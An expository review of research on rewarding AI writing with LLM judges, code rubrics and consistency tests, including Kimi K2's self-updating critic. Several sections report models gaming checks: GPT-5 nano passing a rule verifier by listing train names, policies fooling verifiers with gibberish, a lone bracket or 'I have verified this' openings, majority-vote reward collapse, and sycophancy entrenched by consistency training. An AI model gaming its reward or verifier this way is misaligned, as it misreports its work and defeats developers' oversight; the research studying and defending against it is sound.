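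RLVRR's style functions are small rubrics written as code. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) try to replace most of a judge's work with such code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 Python programs from ten rubrics. A program for logical coherence, for example, can compare the words in successive parts of a text and lower the score if the topic drifts or the text breaks off. The researchers kept the most accurate programs, fewer than twenty, and combined their votes.

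On five sets of general preferences, the programs picked the better answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. They were about as accurate as a judge with 13 billion parameters and 47 times as fast. When the programs give conflicting or uncertain results, the system can pass the case to a language model.

These data were not a test of fiction. A program that penalises topic drift would probably mark down the story of the singer, because the shampoo appears only in the last sentence. The programs also scored only fixed answers, as RewardAgent did in its benchmark tests, so no policy could learn to exploit the programs.

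### Showing the reference to a judge

A judge can use a reference more flexibly than a keyword match can, because it can recognise the same idea in different words. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose between answers that people had already compared. With a standard prompt, the models agreed with people 72.3% of the time. Adding an answer by GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it raised agreement to 79.1%. The researchers' own prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so the reference accounts for most of the gain.

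They then used such judges in training. Llama 3 8B was first trained to imitate answers by DeepSeek-V3. It then wrote five answers to each prompt and judged them using DeepSeek's answer as a reference, and was trained with DPO to prefer the best to the worst. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 53.9 after imitation to 73.1, compared with 67.5 when it judged without the reference. Choosing the best and worst answers by ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, gave only 56.4. Like the poor result for BLEU, this suggests that overlap with a whole reference is a bad measure of quality, even if a few well-chosen keywords can be useful.

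On creative tasks, the reference still helped Llama considerably but helped a Qwen model less. Shi and colleagues suspect that a model needs more extensive training before it can use a reference well on these tasks. The judge's instructions may also have limited the gain, because they discouraged material beyond the reference, which makes sense for a factual question but penalises invention in a story. Training was also offline, as with RewardAgent, so we can learn little about exploitation from the results.

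### Learning to write by learning to choose

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, train the policy mostly on multiple-choice questions instead of scoring its writing. They take existing pairs of better and worse answers, put each pair in random order, and ask the policy which answer is better. The policy reasons, then answers A or B, and a program compares the letter with the key. The reward depends only on the letter, so flattery and padding can't earn it.

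The answer key still records somebody's preference, and a policy can learn shortcuts for guessing it. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their Reddit pairs for length, the preferred story was the longer one in 65% of them, so a policy could have reached that accuracy by always picking the longer story.

Skill at choosing did not carry over to writing on its own. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy only on these questions, its reasoning improved but its answers became very short. They therefore added a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model, on about 1,000 prompts and at a tenth of the weight. These are the results on two creative writing benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers:

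| Training | Creative Writing v3 | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.60 | 2.50 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 58.28 | 4.40 |
| Reward model, about 20,000 prompts | 69.52 | 4.82 |
| Choosing, plus a little reward model | 75.65 | 6.22 |

The method beat the reward model by only one point on Creative Writing v3 with a smaller reasoning model, and scored slightly lower than the reward model with a non-reasoning model.

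The gain may come from learning to choose. But training on the reward model's scores for 20,000 prompts may also have done harm that training on 1,000 did not, since it lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test of general chat, from 1.98 to 1.57. The researchers didn't test the small amount of reward-model training without the questions, which would separate these explanations.

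Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested more directly whether a model can recognise better stories than it usually writes. They had two small Qwen3 models write several stories for a prompt and pick the best by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and its preference grew with the number of stories and the size of the model.

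Their training method uses this ability by having a frozen copy of the original model compare the policy's stories two at a time on a single criterion, such as plot. Every 100 steps, the method adds a new criterion and gives it half the total weight, so that the scoring changes before the policy can exploit it. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained 4-billion-parameter model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on scores from a fixed rubric.

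With the fixed rubric, the reward climbed almost to its maximum while the win rate showed no consistent improvement. In another test, the researchers trained on one criterion at a time. The policy kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked around step 100 and then fell. The judge in these experiments had no outside check, but a program could have detected that the fixed-rubric models repeated phrases more and sometimes put non-English text into their stories.

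### When the stories become alike

A model can write good stories and still be a poor writer if those stories are all alike. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten language models with stories people had written for the same forum prompts. The models' stories resembled each other more than the human ones did, by both human and automatic judgments of similarity. The strongest models converged on a generic story that was close to many individual human stories, but their stories as a group lacked the variety of the human collection. Raising the randomness of the output or telling the model what to avoid made little difference.

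*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) attributes the low diversity of LLM stories largely to post-training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rewarding each story separately does not discourage sameness across stories. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved individual stories but made them less diverse as a group.

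Jiang and colleagues looked for this problem in RLVRR by measuring word overlap among five answers to the same prompt. The overlap was 24.0 with RLVRR and 23.9 with the reward model, so the references did not make the wording more uniform. But word overlap does not measure similarity of plot, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on diversity, describes evidence that stories with different wording can still reuse the same plot elements.

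GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, so a developer can reward differences within the group. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* rewards differences in genre, style, tone and named entities, while trying to keep a basic level of quality. Names are easy to count, but a policy could vary them without changing the plot.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found that rewarding a policy's own confidence makes it collapse toward highly probable text with less variety and meaning. Their correction rewards text to which a specialised model assigns a higher probability than a general model does, and adjusts for how probable the text is.

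### How well judges predict readers

Because programs can check so little of a story, the quality of the judge matters more here than in software. LitBench tests judges on 2,480 pairs of human stories. In each pair, the story labelled better had clearly more votes, even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers 73% of the time, while small open models scored 56% to 60%. Reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 other pairs scored 78%, but a version that reasoned first scored 72%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better, but none can be expected to reach 100% because votes also reflect humour, timing and an author's reputation.

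The 78% applies to stories written by people, but a judge used in training has to score stories written by a language model. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. People preferred the highest-scored story only 56.4% of the time. This is a small advantage over chance for stories at opposite ends of the ranking, though Fein and colleagues take it as support for the reward model. On four of five other benchmarks, which consist largely of AI-written and edited text, the reward model's accuracy was between 47% and 54%.

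LLM judges may also prefer writing that resembles their own. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated stories without being told who had written them. The model's scores differed significantly from the human scores on all 11 dimensions of creativity, and the model favoured the AI-written stories.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a similar bias in expository writing. Experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an automated judge rated the human drafts 310 on overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. The judge agreed moderately with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, which is close to something a program could look up. It was much less reliable on the quality of the analysis.

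Some of the training experiments used human readers. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories for Motwani and colleagues, and preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time, close to GPT-5.2's figure. Liao and colleagues report that RLMR won 72.75% of pairwise comparisons by human experts. Both results are good evidence that these methods improved the writing. Testing for exploitation, however, would require readers to rate stories from several points in a training run, which none of these studies did. Motwani and colleagues' evidence of exploitation comes from the run with the fixed rubric, but GPT-5.2 judged those stories, not the annotators.

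## Consistency tests

A program can test a judge of stories even when it can check very little of the stories themselves. A *consistency test* compares answers that should match or fit together, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. For example, a judge that prefers the first of two stories should still prefer that story when their order is swapped. A program can make this comparison, but all the answers come from the model being tested, which limits what a pass can prove.

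### Rules for answers that nobody can mark

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for systems stronger than the people who evaluate them. For a model $f$ and two inputs $a$ and $b$, a rule has the form

$$\text{if } R(a, b) \text{ holds, then } S(f(a), f(b)) \text{ must hold}$$

where $R$ is a relation between inputs that a person can verify, and $S$ is a relation that correct outputs must then satisfy. If the inputs satisfy $R$ and the outputs break $S$, at least one output is wrong, though the test doesn't reveal which.

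The first tests used chess, where programs play far better than any human. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to a position without pawns or castling. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Across 200,000 such positions, rotations and reflections changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. An algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

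They also asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the answer. GPT-4 was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of the negated questions and 12.5% of the reworded ones. When the researchers told it to work out the opposite question and answer both together, negation failures fell to 2.9% and rewording failures rose to 17.3%. That rise is about five questions out of 104 and could be chance, but reducing negation failures clearly did not reduce rewording failures.

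A developer can run the same tests on an LLM judge: swap the order of the two letters to the tenant, repeat or reword the question, ask which letter is worse instead of better, or compare three letters in pairs.

### Swapping the order

Many judges' preferences depend heavily on the order in which they see the options. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs in both orders, with no ties allowed. The judges chose the same position both times, and so reversed their preference, on 24% (gpt-oss-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency rates of 25.3% to 76.2% for three smaller judges.

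Position bias also depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever came second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found only a slight position bias in the same model on general conversations.

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the scores. Suppose a judge's score for a letter is its true quality, plus 0.1 for every hundred words, plus 0.3 if the letter comes first:

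| Letter | True quality | Length bonus | Score if first | Score if second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 200 words | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Padded, 500 words | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Padded, 800 words | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.55 |

The judge scores the honest letter above the padded 500-word letter when the honest one comes first (1.2 to 1.1) and below it when the honest one comes second (0.9 to 1.4). The swap test detects an error because the verdict changes with the order. Averaging the scores from both orders cancels the position bonus, since both letters get an equal share of it. But the padded letter still wins by 0.2, even though its true quality is 0.1 lower.

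Let $\Delta q$ be the difference in quality between two letters, $\Delta B$ the difference in bias from features of the text, such as length, and $p$ the bonus for coming first. One letter's lead over the other is $\Delta q + \Delta B + p$ when it comes first and $\Delta q + \Delta B - p$ when it comes second. Averaging the two cancels $p$ but leaves $\Delta q + \Delta B$, so all of the length bias remains.

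The 800-word letter beats the honest one in both orders. If the policy pads its letters further, this judge's verdicts become more consistent and the swap test stops detecting errors. An inconsistent verdict proves that the judge made an error, but a judge can also pass the test by making the same mistake every time.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges and found that two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were consistent but biased. Both had a reliability above 0.95 when asked the same question again, but Qwen favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons and Gemini in about 62%. The study set the randomness of the judges' output to zero, which makes it easy to score well on repeated questions.

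For all 21 judges, they also found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning. This is encouraging, but the answers came from fixed benchmarks, not from a policy trained against these judges.

### Cycles

A judge that ranks answer A above B and B above C should also rank A above C. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having judges compare four answers to each prompt in pairs. The rankings contained at least one cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

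Their training method uses transitivity to filter the verdicts:

1. A judge compares every pair of answers in the group.
2. A program puts the answers in order, mainly by wins minus losses.
3. It deletes any verdict that contradicts this order.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 prompts. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 49.1 to 52.9 with the filter and to 51.6 with plain win rates. Each figure averages five runs, which varied by about a point, so the filter's 1.3-point advantage is small. GPT-4.1 judged the answers after training, but they did not track whether the training judge's score drifted from a reference during training. The result suggests that less noise helps a little, but does not show whether exploitation fell.

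Liu and colleagues point out that a steady preference for longer answers creates no cycles. A judge that ranked letters by word count alone would pass every transitivity test, so the filter would delete none of its verdicts.

A judge can also become more consistent while becoming less useful. With the most accurate of four prompts, Qwen3-32B was right 85.7% of the time and produced cycles in 6.7% of cases. The most cautious prompt reduced cycles to 2.3% of cases but lowered accuracy to 76.8%. It led to more ties, which can't be part of a cycle.

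Nor does every cycle come from a slip. *TAME* (2026) gives a set of scores that produces one without any error. Here is the example recast as ratings of three letters out of 10:

| Quality | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Tact | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Fit to the tenant | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A judge that prefers whichever answer is better on most qualities can prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C while applying that criterion correctly each time. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) describes such preferences as common when LLM judges evaluate an answer on several objectives. Violating a consistency rule proves an error only if the rule applies to the task, and transitivity applies if the judge is supposed to measure a single overall quality. Paraphrase tests have a similar weakness, since rewording can slightly change the question's meaning.

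### Renaming the trains

A consistency test can also examine the policy's answer instead of the judge. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used one to expose models that passed a program's check without doing the task.

Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains and checks that it produces the right labels. It doesn't compare the rule's text with a reference answer, because correct rules can take many forms.

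Listing the eastbound trains by name also produces the right labels. Some models did this, much as a coding agent may write a program that works only for the test inputs. GPT-5 once wrote the list in the form of a rule, under which a train goes east if it contains any of several individually named cars.

To detect this, the researchers gave every train and car a new name, left colours and other features alone, and applied the model's original rule again. A real rule still works, while a list of the old names fails. The table shows the approximate share of the 250 hardest problems on which each model passed:

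| Model | Original names | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% |

GPT-5 nano scored highest of these models on the original check, although it found a real rule for only about 3% of the problems. Across all 1,000 problems, GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low reasoning effort and more than 80 at high effort.

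Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training on verifiable rewards, since none of the models without that training took any. But OLMo 3 32B had that training and also took none, while OLMo 3.1, which trained for longer, took 13. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

The paper's training experiment is stronger evidence. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the check after renaming. In the run rewarded by the original check, the two checks agreed until about step 250. Then the reward from the original check kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

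Here a consistency test did stop an exploit when it was part of the reward. It worked because the verifier had the correct labels and the researchers knew that names were irrelevant to the rule. The test would not stop a policy from listing each eastbound train's full description, because those descriptions still hold after renaming. For the tenant's letter, a developer could change the landlord's name and expect the same advice, but a letter full of padding would also pass.

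### Rewarding a judge for steady verdicts

Several groups have made consistency part of the judge's own training. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on pairs in which one answer was known to be better. In one version, the judge earned a reward only if it chose that answer in both orders. These are the results on a benchmark of answers with known correctness:

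| Reward | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order separately | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Only if right in both | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

The judge became more consistent, but it was no more accurate when it saw the answers in a single order. Another version scored each answer separately, so order could not affect its scores. It ranked the pair correctly 53.8% of the time and gave both answers the same score 9.4% of the time.

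*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without known answers. The judge compares the same pair of answers eight times, and a program scores each verdict −1 if it favours the first answer or +1 if it favours the second. The program adds the average of these scores to the average of the labels it gave the pair earlier in training, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the second answer, for an average of +0.25, but the earlier labels average −0.5. The sum is −0.25, so the program labels the first answer as better and penalises the five verdicts that disagree. The judge also earns a small bonus for explanations that resemble its other explanations.

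For Qwen3-8B, this raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%. Training on majority votes without the earlier labels reached 71.7%, and training on human labels reached 72.5%. So agreement can help show which answer is better. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer would produce the same label each time and be rewarded for repeating it. All the benchmarks used fixed answers, and Liang and colleagues did not train a policy against the judge.

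*reWordBench* (Meta, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect on a policy. It trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, then used them to align a language model. The resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs from a model aligned using a conventionally trained reward model. This is evidence of better answers, but a reward model can still overrate every paraphrase of a bad answer equally.

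### When the majority writes the answer key

The policy can also supply its own reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter maths model write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. This reward used no outside evidence, unlike the knowledge-consistency reward for factual answers, which compares claims with facts found in Wikipedia.

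On two of three training sets, the method raised test accuracy about as high as training with the real answer key did. On the third, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the answer key kept improving the model. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the policy had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. All 32 solutions then agreed, so they all earned full reward.

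GRPO's formula shows how a milder version of this starts. Suppose ten of sixteen solutions share one wrong answer. Each of the ten gets an advantage of +0.77, and the other six get −1.29, even if they are correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority reward drives a policy toward its most probable answer, right or wrong. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a bonus for variety that treats all answers alike can keep the correct answer among the samples but can't make it the majority.

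Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. An open-ended task has no such set, so a developer would have to rely on a reference judge or human readers.

### Habits that survive

Whether consistency training removes a bad habit may depend on how stable the habit already is. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute by training open models to misbehave and then applying seven kinds of consistency training. Some models hacked rewards, for example by writing code that fit only the test cases. Others were *sycophantic*, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

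Two of the methods pair an ordinary prompt with a version that contains a cue for the bad behaviour, and train the model to respond to both in the same way. One matches the model's outputs and the other its internal activations. These are the average changes in how often the models misbehaved, in percentage points:

| What the training matches | Reward hacking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | −48.5 | +10.0 |
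| Internal activations | −55.2 | +18.8 |

The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to ordinary prompts, so the training spread the sycophancy instead of removing it. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is more brittle than sycophancy. Their models hacked in many different ways, while the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise.

In the other five methods, the model generates its own training examples and, in most cases, selects or revises them. These methods also tended to reduce reward hacking and increase sycophancy. In a control experiment, the researchers trained each model on one answer that the model itself had written for each prompt, with no test of agreement, and reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points. Much of the fall in reward hacking under these five methods therefore probably came from retraining on the model's own text.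 Sycophancy hardly changed in the control, but it rose by 4.2 points when the researchers chose the answer in which the model was most confident, and by 7.8 when they had the model revise its answer.

Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training but barely rose in the versions with it. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting stable habits such as sycophancy before any consistency training, and testing the model again afterwards.

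## Training the judge on tasks with known answers

A consistency test can show that a judge made a mistake, but not which of its verdicts was wrong. In maths and coding, a program can often identify the wrong verdict by comparing it with the right answer or running the code. A developer can therefore train the judge on these tasks and then use it on letters and stories, which have no known answer to check its verdicts against. The policy can't game the maths and coding checks when it writes a letter, because they play no part in scoring the letter. But the checks help only if what the judge learns from maths and code carries over to judging advice and tact.

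### How Kimi K2 trains its own critic

Kimi K2 is a model with a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. During training it plays two roles: the *actor* writes answers, and the *critic* compares them. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a loop that works as follows:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
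2. The actor writes several answers to an open-ended prompt.
3. The critic compares the answers in pairs, using rubrics, and ranks them. The ranking provides the reward.
4. The actor also answers prompts with verifiable rewards, such as maths problems. These answers and their results continuously update the critic.
5. The updated critic returns to ranking open-ended answers.

The critic uses several kinds of rubrics. Under the *core* rubrics, answers should be brief but complete, conversationally natural, and objective in tone, without flattery. The *prescriptive* rubrics, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid opening compliments such as "Good question!" and sentences explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own judgment of quality.

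Moonshot acknowledges that these rules also penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear recommendation, so the model may sound more certain than it should. If the tenant's letter said that the notice period might differ for employees who rent from their employer, the critic could mark it down, even though the tenant needs to know this.

The report gives no formula for updating the critic. In the simplest version, the critic would compare a solution that passed the check with one that failed, and training would make it more likely to prefer the one that passed. Because these solutions come from the current actor, the critic is always trained on the kind of text it has to judge. This could counter the problem Gao and colleagues identified, that a judge's errors grow as the policy drifts away from the judge's training data. Suppose the actor starts to end wrong solutions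 with "I have verified this result". The check still fails them, so the critic can learn to ignore the phrase, and it may then ignore it in a letter too. But this training doesn't correct the critic for a trick that appears only in letters.

Moonshot also uses "verifiable" broadly. Its verifiable tasks include some where a language model judges whether instructions were followed, and others where a trained judge looks for unsupported claims. The report does not specify which of these tasks update the critic. If all of them do, the critic is trained partly on other models' judgments.

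### A claim without a comparison

According to *Kimi K2*, this process "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data" and leads to improvements in areas including creative writing. To support this claim, the report does not compare an updated critic with one that stayed fixed. A direct test would train two copies of the model, freeze one copy's critic after the first step, and have people compare the copies' open-ended answers at several points in training.

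Kimi K2 wrote good open-ended answers by the standards of its time. In July 2025, it ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where users vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. It also scored 85.0% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, but the votes are better evidence because the Llama policies that deceived their judges scored even higher on those prompts. Kimi K2 also differed from its competitors in size, data and nearly everything else, so we can't tell from its rank what the critic's updates contributed.

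The successor's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes using such judges more widely. They score coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other files on qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal, often in addition to a verified reward. Moonshot says it now guards against reward hacking by using several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks. The description of these judges does not mention updating them on verified results, and the report again includes no experiment isolating the effect of doing so.

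### Rewarding a judge for the right verdict

Other developers train a separate judge by reinforcement learning. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, one of which is known to be better, and writes several assessments that each end in a verdict. A program gives each verdict a reward of 1 if it picks the better answer and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 this way, and found that requiring the right verdict with the answers shown in both orders made the judge more consistent but no more accurate.

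A verdict on a pair has only two possible values, so a judge can often be right by luck. Suppose it finds the real difference in a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

and guesses make up $(1-k)/(1+k)$ of its rewarded verdicts. A judge with 70% accuracy has $k = 0.4$, so 43% of its rewards come from guesses, and training reinforces whatever reasoning happened to go with them. A reward for being right in both orders lowers this share to 27% if the judge guesses afresh each time. It does nothing about a judge that picks the longer answer whenever it is unsure, because that guess is the same in both orders.

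*EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques that people wrote to reduce the role of luck. One model learns from these critiques which points matter in an assessment, then produces similar points for pairs that have a label but no critique. The judge gets extra reward for assessments that cover these points. When all the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong, a reward for the verdict alone would teach it nothing, so the method uses the points to guide new attempts.

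This improved both models it was tried on across seven benchmarks for judges. One was LitBench, the collection of Reddit stories, so this kind of training can make a language model a better judge of fiction. But the judge learned from people's reasons for preferring an answer, which may well include taste, so the result is weak evidence that maths and code can teach a judge about stories. The benchmarks also use fixed answers, so they don't test whether a model could learn to exploit the judge.

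Without labels, a developer can reward a critic for being useful. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for a critic that comments on a draft before the policy revises it. The first rates the comment alone on six qualities, such as whether it is specific and constructive. The second ignores the comment and gives 1 if the revision is better than the draft, 0.5 if they are about equal, and 0 if it is worse. The third rates the comment and the revision together. The second comes closest to a check, because a comment that sounds wise gets full reward only if it leads to a better revision. But a language model decides whether the revision is better. If that model favors long answers, training will push the critic toward comments that make the draft longer.

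### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

A judge can become more accurate on labelled answers and still be worse to train against. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found this in maths, where the verifier only had to decide whether a policy's answer matched the answer key. When the three programs they tested as verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But, like the program in the HERO experiments, they often rejected correct answers written in an unexpected format. On average, they rejected 14% of correct answers, and this share rose as the models writing the answers got stronger.

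The researchers therefore had a language model recheck every answer that the program rejected. They used a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, first as released and then fine-tuned to verify answers. On these rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62.

They then used each version to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. The table gives the average score on six sets of maths problems at the best point in each run:

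| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 55.0 |
| Program and original model | 57.3 |
| Program and fine-tuned model | 55.6 |

The more accurate verifier led to the smaller gain. After about 450 training iterations, the reward it gave jumped, while the reward that GPT-4o would have given the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long, meaningless text. The score of 55.6 is from before training collapsed.

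To see how easily different verifiers could be fooled, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of trick answer for 471 problems. A *misleading opening*, for instance, announces that the answer is known to be correct. These are the results for four verifiers, with the last three columns showing how often each accepted a wrong answer:

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Misleading opening | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
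|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, original | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning halved the rate at which the DeepSeek model accepted gibberish, but gibberish was still one of the tricks that the policy learned. Training can reinforce a trick that rarely works. If the policy can't solve a problem and the judge accepts one nonsense answer in a group of sixteen, that answer gets an advantage of about +3.9, and training makes it more likely.

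The original DeepSeek model was also easy to fool, although the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the tricks, in which case a stronger policy might find them. A test with trick answers can reveal a weakness that does not show up in training.

Fine-tuning does not always make a verifier fragile. xVerify also learned from labelled answers, but it resisted nearly all the tricks. When the researchers trained a policy against it, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Unlike the other three, it gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a trick more chances to work. Among judges that rate whole answers, however, Liu and colleagues found that only those that reasoned first avoided open hacking. A direct verdict may be enough for xVerify because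 matching an answer to a key is a much narrower task.

The researchers didn't update the fine-tuned verifier during the run. If they had, as Moonshot does with its critic, the verifier would have been trained on answers with the curly brackets soon after the policy began to write them, and a program would have marked those answers wrong. That could have stopped this exploit in maths. A program can't check letters and stories this way, so updates would work there only if the same trick also appeared in the maths answers.

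### What could carry over from maths to a letter

There is good reason to expect some transfer from judging maths to judging letters, because both require a judge to read the whole question, notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, and not accept a claim just because the writer makes it. In more than a third of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. A proof that covers only one of two required cases has the same kind of gap, so training with a check on proofs or programs could teach a judge to look for it.

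Training on checked tasks can also improve a model on quite different tasks. After *Kimi K2.5* trained on visual problems with checkable outcomes, such as counting objects and reading charts, its scores on tests without images rose, from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. However, these tests have right answers, and they measure how well the model answers questions, not how well it judges someone else's writing.

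The main objection is that training on tasks with known answers teaches a judge to detect errors, but some judgements depend on taste or values. Two housing advisers could agree on every fact in a tenant's case and still disagree about whether the tenant should risk a dispute with a landlord who is also their employer, because they weigh the flat and the job differently. Training the judge on more corrected maths solutions can't teach it which adviser is right.

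Training on maths can also preserve or strengthen a judge's existing biases. Suppose a judge's score is a weighted sum of accuracy, tact and length, each measured from 0 to 1. The starting weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so length counts far too much. Training on maths raises the weight on accuracy to 0.8 but doesn't change the weight on tact, because tact doesn't affect whether a solution is correct. The weight on length might fall to 0 if long and short solutions are equally likely to be right, but it might stay at 0.5 if longer solutions are right more often.

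| Letter | Accuracy, tact, length | Before training | After, length irrelevant in maths | After, length helpful in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Long and wrong | 0, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Long, accurate and tactless | 1, 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

In both cases the judge learns to rank the careful letter above the wrong one, so its ability to catch errors has carried over. But in the last column it still scores the long, tactless letter above the careful one. A policy trained against this judge would soon stop making factual errors and then raise its score by writing longer letters. Real judges are more complex than a weighted sum of three numbers, but the example shows why a developer should check which features go with correct answers in the verified tasks. Balancing the pairs for length, as Fein and colleagues did with their Reddit stories,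 would remove this particular bias toward length.

### Judging research proposals

One way to examine transfer is to ask models that already excel at maths and code to judge something that has no answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* with AI safety research proposals. They wanted to know whether language models could take over some of the judgment that such research requires, because the answers to many of its questions, such as what risks future systems will pose, can't be checked today.

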